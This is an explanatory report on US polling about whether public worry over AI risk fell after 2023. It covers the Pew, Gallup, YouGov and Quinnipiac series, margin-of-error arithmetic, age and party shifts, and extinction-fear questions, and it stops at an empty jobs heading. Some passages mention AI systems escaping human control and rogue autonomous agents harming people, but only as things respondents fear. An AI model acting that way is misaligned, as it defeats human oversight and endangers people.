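# Polling evidence on whether public concern about AI risk fell after 2023

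## What changed in AI policy after 2023, and what would show that public concern fell?

Public concern about AI risk is the worry people express, mostly in surveys, about harm from artificial intelligence. The harms range from lost jobs and faked videos to systems that escape human control and human extinction. American pollsters began to ask about these harms regularly in the early 2020s, and some have repeated the same questions year after year. In 2023 the US government and many other governments treated the dangers of advanced AI as a priority. By the middle of 2025 the US federal government had turned away from safety rules for the most capable models. Polls can largely show whether the public also became less concerned.

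### The attention of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within six months, the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly warning about the technology they were building. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement on extinction risk (InformationWeek, *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*). The statement, released on 30 May, was the best-known warning of the year. Its one sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people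 signed (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). Bengio testified to the same Senate subcommittee in July.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies had to report on their training runs, how they protected the finished model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model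 trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop a release.

Two days later the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and gave developers a particular responsibility for safety testing, which involves checking models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release.

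### The policy retreat

The first large setback for safety rules came in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess whether the models could cause mass harm and to keep a way to shut them down. Federal policy turned against such rules only when the presidency changed.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda for revocation, on subjects from refugees to drug prices. Trump gave no reason specific to AI, but he described the previous administration's practices in general as "deeply unpopular". That is a claim about public opinion, but it would be hard to test for each of the 78 items.

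Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy, directed officials to identify agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way, and called for an action plan within 180 days. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) came out on 23 July 2025 and opens with a statement by Trump that the country must hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). But three weeks before the plan's release, the Senate had voted 99–1 against a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Trump returned to that aim in a December executive order.

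Officials may have changed policy because the public had become less worried, or they may have changed it while the public was still worried. The dates alone can't be used to tell which happened, because the orders and the plan would read the same either way. A new president also reverses many policies at once for reasons unrelated to shifts in public opinion on each one. Settling the question requires evidence of whether the public's concern changed over time.

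### Four things that polls measure

"Concern about AI" can mean at least four things, which pollsters ask about separately. General worry is a person's overall feeling about the technology. Belief in a particular danger is the expectation that AI will cause a specific harm, such as destroying jobs or helping terrorists. A policy preference is a view about what government or companies should do. Salience is how much the issue matters to someone compared with other issues.

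Different measures of public concern about AI can move independently, so looking at only one question can miss a change. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life went from 51% in August 2024 to 52% in June 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

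Support for safety rules and the salience of AI to voters can also change independently of worry. People can want safety testing without being very worried about AI, just as most people favour food inspection without being afraid of their food. They can also think AI is very dangerous and still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. A politician who drops a safety rule may therefore expect few voters to punish the decision, and can be right even if most voters are worried. A fall in salience would be a different finding from a fall in worry, with different consequences.

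### Trend questions and panels

A trend question is one that a pollster repeats in the same words so that the answers can be compared over time. Since December 2022, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. An earlier version, from November 2021, first explained what "artificial intelligence computer programs" do and used that phrase in the question. The 2021 figure is therefore similar to the later ones but not strictly part of the same series. Questions from two different pollsters are even less comparable. If one finds 70% worried in 2023 and another finds 60% in 2025, the gap may come entirely from the wording or from who answered.

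Who answers a poll depends on how the pollster recruits its panel. Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC use probability-based panels, whose members they recruit by random selection from the whole population. Opt-in panels, such as YouGov's, consist of people who signed up to take surveys. The pollster then weights their answers, counting some people more than others, so that the sample resembles the population.

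Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples with three probability-based samples, each of about 5,000 adults, in the summer of 2021. It checked their answers against 28 figures from government surveys and records. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2. Much of the error seemed to come from "bogus" respondents who say yes to nearly everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability-based panels.

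One of the three probability-based panels was Pew's own, so Pew was partly evaluating its own work. It did report that all three, including its own, overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point. Probability-based panels recruit at random, but most of the people they contact don't take part. For the June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a response rate of 12% to the recruitment surveys. Of those respondents, 74% agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 86% of the panelists sampled for the survey answered. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, so probability-based panels rely on weighting too.

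For a trend, though, the size of an error matters less than whether it changes. If a panel always overstates worry by five points, the error cancels out when years are compared. A changing error does not cancel, and there is reason to think that errors in opt-in surveys have been changing. Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), a talk to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), collected the recent evidence. Langer is a pollster and a committed critic of opt-in methods, but some of his evidence comes from opt-in pollsters themselves. YouGov, for example, acknowledged that fraudulent respondents had shifted the key result of a 2024 British survey on churchgoing by a few points because it had not applied its anti-fraud checks properly. Langer also cited a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases across several panels, and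 in 41% in one. The changes in concern at issue here are also about a few points, so either an influx of bots or their successful removal could produce a false trend.

### How large a change has to be

The margin of error is the range within which a result would usually vary by the chance of who was sampled. "Usually" means 95 times in 100 by convention. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ give a certain answer, the margin is

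$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 people and an answer near 50%, where the margin is widest, this comes to 3.1 points.

A change between two polls has a larger margin than either poll alone, since chance affects both. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, a note he revised in 2007, gives the formula for two independent samples:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

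For two simple random samples of 1,000 with answers near 50%, the margin of error for the change between them is 4.4 points, so a drop from 52% to 48% would not be statistically significant. When both polls have the same margin of error, multiplying it by 1.41, the square root of two, gives the margin for the change. In Franklin's example, President George W. Bush's approval rating went from 36% in January 2007 to 32% in February in two polls of about 1,000 people. That 4-point drop was not significant because it needed to exceed 4.15 points.

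Weighting makes estimates from real polls more variable than those from a simple random sample. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) warns that this increase, called the design effect, can enlarge the margin of error substantially. A design effect of 1.5, for example, means that the variance is 50% higher than in a simple random sample, which multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.5. The table applies the formula to two polls of equal size with answers near 50%.

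| People in each poll | Change needed, simple random samples | Change needed, design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 points | 7.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 3.8 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

The June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center had 3,488 respondents. The simple formula would give a margin of 1.7 points, and the published one, which allows for weighting, is 1.8. Two surveys with that margin would need to differ by about 2.5 points. By that standard the seven-point rise in the expectation of job losses is real and the one-point rise in general worry is indistinguishable from noise. (The formula is a little strict here. Pew draws each survey from one standing panel, so some people may have answered both times, and that overlap tends to make the comparison steadier than one between two separate samples.)

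This arithmetic does not strictly apply to opt-in panels. AAPOR restricts the margin of error to surveys in which everyone has a known chance of selection. Gallup, the polling company, makes the same point about opt-in web panels and adds that they leave out people without internet access, which could well matter when the subject is AI. The thresholds in the table are best treated as a rough minimum for a trend from an opt-in panel.

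Failing the test is weak evidence that nothing changed. If worry truly fell by 4.4 points between two polls, each a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the test would detect the fall only about half the time. A flat result is better reported as an upper limit on how far worry fell. Having more than two polls helps, because a steady drift across many polls can show a real trend even when each step is too small to be statistically significant, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. But more polls also produce more misleading results by chance. Of 590 national polls on the 2012 presidential race, Pew would have expected about 30 to miss by more than their margin of error through chance alone. Pollsters ask dozens of questions about AI, so someone looking for a single alarming or reassuring drop will probably find one.

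### Why the baseline is 2023

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. This 15-point rise is far outside any margin of error, but it is little help in judging whether concern fell after 2023, because the increase came before the policy retreat began. The figure was 38% in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and had reached 52% by the start of August 2023. The series therefore shows a large increase if measured from 2021 or 2022, but no change if measured from August 2023.

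The August 2023 survey is a good starting point because it came after the extinction statement and before Biden's order and the Bletchley summit. Starting in 2023 does make a fall somewhat easier to find, because alarm was unusually high that year and could be expected to ease without any deep change of mind. A series that stays level from then is therefore stronger evidence of lasting concern than one that stays level from an ordinary year. Many useful AI questions were first asked in 2024 or later, so they would not show a fall if worry dropped in the winter after Bletchley and then held steady.

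## Did general worry about AI fall?

Americans were about as worried about AI in 2026 as in 2023, but polls differ on what happened in between. Pew's figure hardly moved. Gallup's dropped by nine points within a year, stayed down for a second year and then recovered almost completely. YouGov's and Quinnipiac University's trends start later, and both show people becoming more negative from 2025. Young adults became much more worried, while people in their fifties and early sixties became less worried.

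### Concern and excitement

Pew Research Center has asked people six times how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life, which makes this the longest American series.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
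| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The big rise in concern in 2023 came mostly from a drop in the share of people with equally mixed feelings, which fell by 10 points between December 2022 and August 2023. The share who were mainly excited fell by 5 points. Since then, the share giving each answer has stayed within two points of its August 2023 level.

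The measured change from 2023 to 2026 is zero, with 52% in both years. The 2026 reading removed most of the reason to suspect a slow decline, which the earlier readings of 52%, 51% and 50% might reasonably have suggested. The rise from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 was too small to be statistically significant. The 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025). If the 2023 survey was about as precise as the last two, a real fall of more than about two and a half points from 2023 to 2026 is unlikely.

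People had much more contact with AI by the end of this period. The share who had heard or read a lot about it rose from 33% in August 2023 to 47% in June 2025. ChatGPT use rose from 18% of adults in 2023 to 44% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), although Pew changed that question in the last year. If people had worried in 2023 mainly because AI was unfamiliar, this exposure should have reduced their worry, but overall worry didn't fall.

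Answers to some of Pew's other questions did change, though not all in the same direction. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives rose from 55% to 61%, while the share who thought they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them fell from 63% to 54%. The shift away from "never" was mostly toward being unsure, as the share who expected to trust AI one day stayed at 13%.

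### Harm and good

Gallup runs an annual survey on business and society with Bentley University. Since 2023, Gallup has asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. It also asks how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The respondents are adults from Gallup's probability-based panel. There were 5,458 in 2023 (Bentley-Gallup, 2023), 5,835 in 2024 and 3,007 in 2025.

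The table combines figures from Gallup (2024), Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The 2024 figure for the middle answer comes from Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the 2023 figure comes from Tech Brew's *Americans side-eye AI in new Gallup poll* (2023). The last column counts people with either "some" or "a lot" of trust.

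| Survey | More harm than good | Equal amounts | More good than harm | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 May 2023 | 40% | 50% | about 10% | 21% |
| 29 April–6 May 2024 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 23% |
| 5–12 May 2025 | 31% | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% | 27% |

This series did fall. The first column dropped 9 points from 2023 to 2024. The margins of error for those years were 1.8 and 2.1 points, so a change had to exceed 2.8 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The 8-point rise from 2025 to 2026 also looks real. The 2025 margin was 2.8 points, and if the 2026 survey was about as precise, the threshold was 4 points. The one-point difference between 2023 and 2026 is well within sampling error.

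The whole fall had happened by early May 2024, months before Governor Newsom vetoed California's safety bill and Donald Trump returned to office, so the policy retreat cannot have caused it. The fall could have contributed to the retreat, though. Gallup's figure was at its lowest in the spring of 2025, between Trump's revocation of Biden's order and the publication of the AI action plan, and an official who followed only this poll could have concluded that alarm had eased. But in the same poll, people who thought AI did more harm than good still outnumbered those who thought it did more good than harm by more than two to one.

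Trust in how businesses use AI is the only measure here on which Americans were clearly more relaxed in 2026 than in 2023. It rose 10 points from 2023 to 2025, then fell 4 points by 2026, which is close to the smallest change the survey could detect. The rise seems to have been specific to AI, because views of business in general barely changed. The share of Americans who thought businesses had a positive effect on people's lives was 63% in 2023 and 65% in 2025. Even in 2026, nearly three-quarters of adults had little or no trust in how businesses use AI.

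### Why Pew and Gallup can disagree

Both companies use probability-based panels, so recruitment doesn't obviously explain the difference. The dates could account for part of it. Gallup's first survey ended on 15 May 2023 and Pew's third began on 31 July. If alarm peaked in May and had eased by August, only Gallup would have measured the peak. But the extinction statement came out on 30 May, between the two surveys, which makes an early peak less likely. The dates also can't easily explain what happened later. Their 2025 surveys were only a month apart, and over the following year Gallup's figure rose by 8 points while Pew's rose by 2.

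A better explanation is that Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks them to judge whether it does more harm than good. Someone can think that AI does as much good as harm and still be more concerned than excited about it. In 2024, 51% were more concerned than excited in Pew's survey, but only 31% saw more harm than good in Gallup's. Sampling error aside, at least a fifth of adults were therefore more concerned than excited but did not think AI was doing more harm than good. The gap between the two figures was 12 points in 2023, 20 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 13 in 2026.

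More than half of Gallup's respondents have chosen "equal amounts" in every survey since 2024, while fewer than four in ten of Pew's have chosen the equivalent. Gallup's "more harm than good" share fell nine points after 2023, while the middle option gained about six points and "more good than harm" only about three, so the fall was largely a shift to the neutral answer. Someone who thought AI harmful in 2023, balanced in 2024 and harmful again in 2026, but was uneasy about it throughout, would have given Pew the same answer every time. This explanation is inferred from totals, since the two companies did not follow the same individuals, but it fits both series.

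### The later questions

YouGov asks its opt-in panel whether the effects of AI on society will be positive, negative or neither. YouGov (2025) reported that the negative share was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in late June. With the same wording, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) reported 49% in January 2026, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) reported 46% at the start of April. Most of these surveys had about 1,100 respondents and margins of error just under 4 points, so a change of less than roughly 5.5 points between two surveys could be sampling error.

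The 13-point rise in the first half of 2025 passes that test easily. The case for a lasting rise is weaker because it depends on the December 2024 reading. From April 2025 to April 2026 the negative share rose by 5 points, just short of the threshold. The positive share is also erratic. It was 36% in April 2025 in YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), then 26% in June and 32% in August in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is unlikely that optimism really fell by 10 points in two months and then recovered more than half of that in the next two. Optimism about AI's effect on society did not clearly grow over a longer period either. The share expecting positive effects was 29% in March 2024, in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), and 31% in April 2026.

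YouGov's surveys also offer a small check on the idea that feelings and judgements move separately. In March 2025, 54% of respondents picked "cautious" and 47% picked "concerned" from a list of feelings about advances in AI, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April 2026 the shares were exactly the same, although the share expecting negative effects on society had risen from 40% to 46%. (Another feeling on the list, "skeptical", went down from 44% to 38%, so not every feeling held still.)

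Quinnipiac University (2026) found a sharper change. Its pollsters ask whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in a person's day-to-day life, with no middle option. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. An 11-point change would be statistically significant even if each poll had only 500 respondents and a design effect of 1.5. Over the same period, the share who were unsure or did not answer fell from 18% to 11%, and the share answering "more good" fell from 38% to 34%. Based on these totals, people without an opinion seem to have formed a negative one more often than optimists changed their minds.

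The majority expecting more harm than good in daily life is also a fairly bleak result, because people are usually more optimistic about AI's effects on their own lives than on society. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 28% expected negative effects on their own lives and 46% expected them on society. Pew found a similar though smaller gap that February. However, the question about daily life had no middle option, which pushes both answers up.

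Several other questions from 2026 could be mistaken for later readings of these series. In a survey from 18 February to 1 March, YouGov asked about the effects AI has had so far, and 43% called its effects on society negative. Placing that figure between the January and April readings would make the negative share appear to dip and then recover. In March, YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist*, found that 47% expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society and 16% expected positive ones. But that question also offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, and 27% chose it. Compared with YouGov's usual question a few weeks later, the negative share is almost the same and the positive share is about half as large.

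In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026, 16% expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected a negative impact, 31% expected an equal mixture, and 13% were not sure. A careless reader could mistake the 16% for a fall in the share who are more concerned than excited about AI, but that is a separate measure, and it was 52% four months later. Pew presents the 16% as a single reading. The figure is plausible, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found 17% expecting positive effects on the country over the next decade and 42% expecting negative ones.

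### Young adults and the middle-aged

Pew Research Center's overall figure stayed flat because two large changes cancelled out. The table shows its published figures for the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
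| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2023 worry rose steadily with age, and under-30s were 19 points less likely than over-65s to be mainly concerned. By 2026 the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and people aged 50 to 64 were the least worried. Over those three years, concern rose by 13 points among under-30s and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Age groups have wider margins of error than whole samples, but even with only 500 people per group and a design effect of 1.5, both changes would exceed the 7.6 points needed for statistical significance. The changes in the other two age groups would not.

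Some of this change comes from people moving into an older age group. A fifth of those aged 50 to 64 in 2026 were in their late forties in 2023, in a less worried age group, which could account for about two of the 12 points. New adults cannot explain the change among the young, because they make up only about a quarter of the 18–29 group. If everyone else in the group had stayed at the 2023 level of 42%, about 94% of the new adults would have to be mainly concerned to bring the group to 55%. Many people who were already in the group must therefore have become more worried. Young people had also become much more likely to expect AI to lead to job losses.

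Pew and Gallup both found that concern about AI rose among adults under 30 from 2024 to 2026. In Gallup's survey, the share of this group who think AI does more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew's figures for the last three of those years were 39%, 47% and 55%. Both also found that concern fell among middle-aged people after 2023. Gallup's share of 45- to 59-year-olds who saw more harm than good fell from 47% to 34% in one year, the largest drop of any age group, while Pew's figure for people aged 50 to 64 fell more gradually, over three years.

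Gallup's and Pew's results differ again for 2026. In Gallup's latest survey, negative views rose most among under-30s, by 11 points, but this group is only about a fifth of American adults and so accounts for only about 2 points of the 8-point overall rise. Older people must have become more negative too, yet in Pew's survey the share of negative views among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 52% to 47%.

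YouGov's surveys are less useful on age. Among under-30s, 56% expected AI to have negative effects on society in January 2026 and 44% did in April, but each survey included fewer than 300 of them. Samples that small can differ by about ten points through chance alone, and Pew found opt-in panels least accurate for young adults. The Pew and Gallup figures deserve much more weight.

### Republicans and Democrats

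The parties also moved in opposite directions. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, broke down Pew's concerned-or-excited question by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, down from 59% in 2023. Among Democrats the figure was 51%, up from 46% in 2023 and 31% in 2021. Republicans had been the more concerned party in the earlier surveys.

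General worry about AI fell after 2023 among Republicans, whose party took over the federal government in 2025. Half of Republicans were still mainly concerned, compared with about one in ten who were mainly excited.

One possible reason is that people are more comfortable with a technology when their own party oversees it. Pew's results on confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly are consistent with this. The share with little or no confidence was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The change of president cannot be the full explanation, because Democrats' concern about AI in daily life had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under Joe Biden.

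Republican attitudes toward AI may have been changing by 2026. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year. This was the largest decline of any political group, though Republicans were still the most trusting. In YouGov's April survey, which counts independents separately, 41% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats expected AI to have negative effects on society, compared with 45% and 48% in January. Each survey included between 300 and 400 people from each party, so neither the gap in April nor its apparent growth since January is firm evidence of a new divide.

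## Did fear of human extinction fall, or give way to other worries?

The share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, then rose to 45% by April 2026. Worry about jobs also rose in 2025 and 2026, so it is hard to argue that near-term worries replaced the fear of extinction.

### YouGov's extinction question

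The main evidence comes from YouGov, which asks members of its opt-in panel how concerned they are, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, eight weeks before the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. The late 2024 figure comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a summary of YouGov's results written for a marketing website.

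| Survey dates | Who answered | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | — | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

The fall from 46% to 36% is far too large to be sampling error. For two simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error for the change would be

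$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.46\times0.54}{20{,}810}+\frac{0.36\times0.64}{1{,}110}}\approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points. Almost all of that comes from the smaller poll, because the larger one has a margin of only 0.7 points by itself.

Weighting raises the threshold. The weights in YouGov's April 2026 survey averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 0.809 (YouGov, 2026). A common approximation puts the design effect at one plus the square of the standard deviation, or about 1.65, which reproduces the survey's published margin of error of 3.8 points. If the two earlier polls had the same design effect, the threshold rises to 3.7 points, still below the measured fall of 10 points.

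Most of the fall came after November 2023. The three-point drop between April and November of that year is barely larger than the 2.9 points needed for those samples to detect a change, while the further seven-point drop by late 2024 exceeds its threshold of 4.6. Governor Newsom vetoed California's safety bill and Donald Trump won the election during the year-long gap between the last two readings, so the series can't show whether concern fell before or after either event.

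### Whether the fall was real

Apart from sampling error, changes YouGov made to its survey between 2023 and 2026 could also have created a false trend. The April 2023 poll had just three questions. YouGov explained that month that people were asked about extinction after a question on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could easily have made them more anxious. In April 2026, the extinction question came at the end of a long survey, after a list of 15 other harms that AI might cause, which could have had the same effect.

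The population also changed, from all adults to adult citizens, but this cannot explain a 10-point fall. Even if one adult in ten were a non-citizen and every non-citizen were concerned about extinction, leaving them out would lower the share only from 46% to 40%, and the real effect must be much smaller. More directly, a longer survey that same April put a reworded version of the question to 1,000 adult citizens and also found 46% concerned.

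A better reason for doubt is that the people who answered in late 2024 seem to have been relaxed about AI in general. Nanji reports that 72% of them were not concerned about losing their jobs or having their hours cut. In April 2026 the figure was 55%, although YouGov asked only people with jobs and Nanji gives his figure for all respondents. The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society was also at its lowest, 34%, in December 2024. One unusually calm sample could explain all of these results, but the March 2025 survey, which had different results on society, put concern about extinction at 37%, so the low reading doesn't come from one sample alone.

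Gallup's probability-based series provides some outside support, since its "more harm than good" share was also lower in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. The timing of the recovery differs between the two series. Gallup's figure was still low in May 2025, while YouGov's extinction figure was back at 43% by the end of June.

This evidence makes it more likely than not that fear of extinction fell temporarily, though the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Even at the low point, more than a third of Americans were concerned. The fear also extended to people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% of whom were concerned in late 2024 that it would end the human race, according to Nanji.

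### The recovery

YouGov found that concern about extinction rose six points between March and June 2025. With about 1,100 people in each survey and the same design effect as before, a change had to exceed 5.2 points to be statistically significant, so this rise was only just significant. The full nine-point rise from late 2024 to April 2026 was clearly significant.

That left the figure one point below its April 2023 level. The threshold for that comparison is 3.9 points, so the true change over the three years could be anywhere from a fall of nearly five points to a small rise. The share who were very concerned was 19% in April 2023 and 18% in April 2026.

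The share of people who were unsure rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in April 2026. Leaving them out makes the recovery look complete, with 53% of the remaining people concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023 and 54% in April 2026. YouGov (2023) conducted the November poll less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit and found that slightly more people were unconcerned than concerned.

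Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, but had split by September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals over that period, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Unless concern fell sharply among people who are neither liberal nor conservative, the overall share must have been higher in September 2026 than in 2023.

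Conservatives' fear of extinction therefore ended up where it began, which is a little surprising because Republicans' general concern about AI in daily life fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025 in Pew's surveys. Conservatives and Republicans are not quite the same group, and the dates differ, but it looks as if many on the right became more comfortable with AI in daily life without becoming any more confident that it won't end humanity. Republicans do seem less alarmed than Democrats about AI risks as a whole. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that later in September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious.

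A second series on catastrophic risk, preferably from a probability-based panel, would be a useful comparison, but such series are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes most surveys about AI as snapshots and comparable data over many years as rare. Some questions also look like additional readings for this series but aren't. In February and March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Because that question didn't ask specifically about AI, adding its result to the AI series would show a small dip that never happened.

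### Why Quinnipiac found 73%

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports a much higher number, with 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac ran this national poll of adults with the university's schools of business and of computing and engineering. It normally uses random-digit dialling. In July 2026, for example, its live interviewers called landlines and cell phones across the contiguous United States, in English or Spanish (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). This method selects people at random, which makes it stronger than YouGov's in that respect.

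Adding Quinnipiac's 73% to the end of YouGov's series and reporting a 28-point jump since April would still be a mistake, because the questions differ. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will* cause the end of the human race, and Quinnipiac asks about whether future systems *could potentially threaten* human survival. Quinnipiac's wording also covers threats that humanity survives. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could reasonably be concerned that it is possible at all.

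Two polls from 2023 suggest how much such a difference can matter. In April, only 46% of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race. In August, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the human race's existence, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on a YouGov survey of registered voters. The polls also differ in that the first measured concern among adults and the second measured belief among voters. Even so, about three-quarters of voters in each party already believed AI could pose this threat more than three years before Quinnipiac's poll, so a similar figure in 2026 is not evidence of a surge.

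The figure is lower still when pollsters ask how *likely* extinction is. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The survey took place in late May and early June, between YouGov's April survey and Quinnipiac's. The three results for 2026 (27%, 45% and 73%) do not contradict one another, but citing only one of them could make the public seem calm or terrified.

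The answer options also matter, though less. YouGov offers "not sure", which 18% chose in April 2026, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Even if everyone who was unsure in YouGov's survey had been concerned, the total would have been 63%, leaving 10 points of the gap that the answer options can't explain.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Quinnipiac released its poll after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own and escape their operators' control. Those warnings could well have raised the 73%. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives did not rise. It was 53% in the same poll, compared with 55% in March.

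Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose human misuse, 33% chose autonomous agents, 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. Because the question forces a choice, the 33% is a poor measure of how many people fear autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on that fear directly in the same month and found that most Americans were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

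The Quinnipiac figures also show that the two fears overlap. Since 73% were concerned about human survival and 52% were more worried about misuse, at least a quarter of adults must have given both answers. The survival question didn't specify how AI would become a threat, so some of them may have feared extinction through misuse, for instance from a weapon that AI helped someone build.

### The country's jobs and one's own

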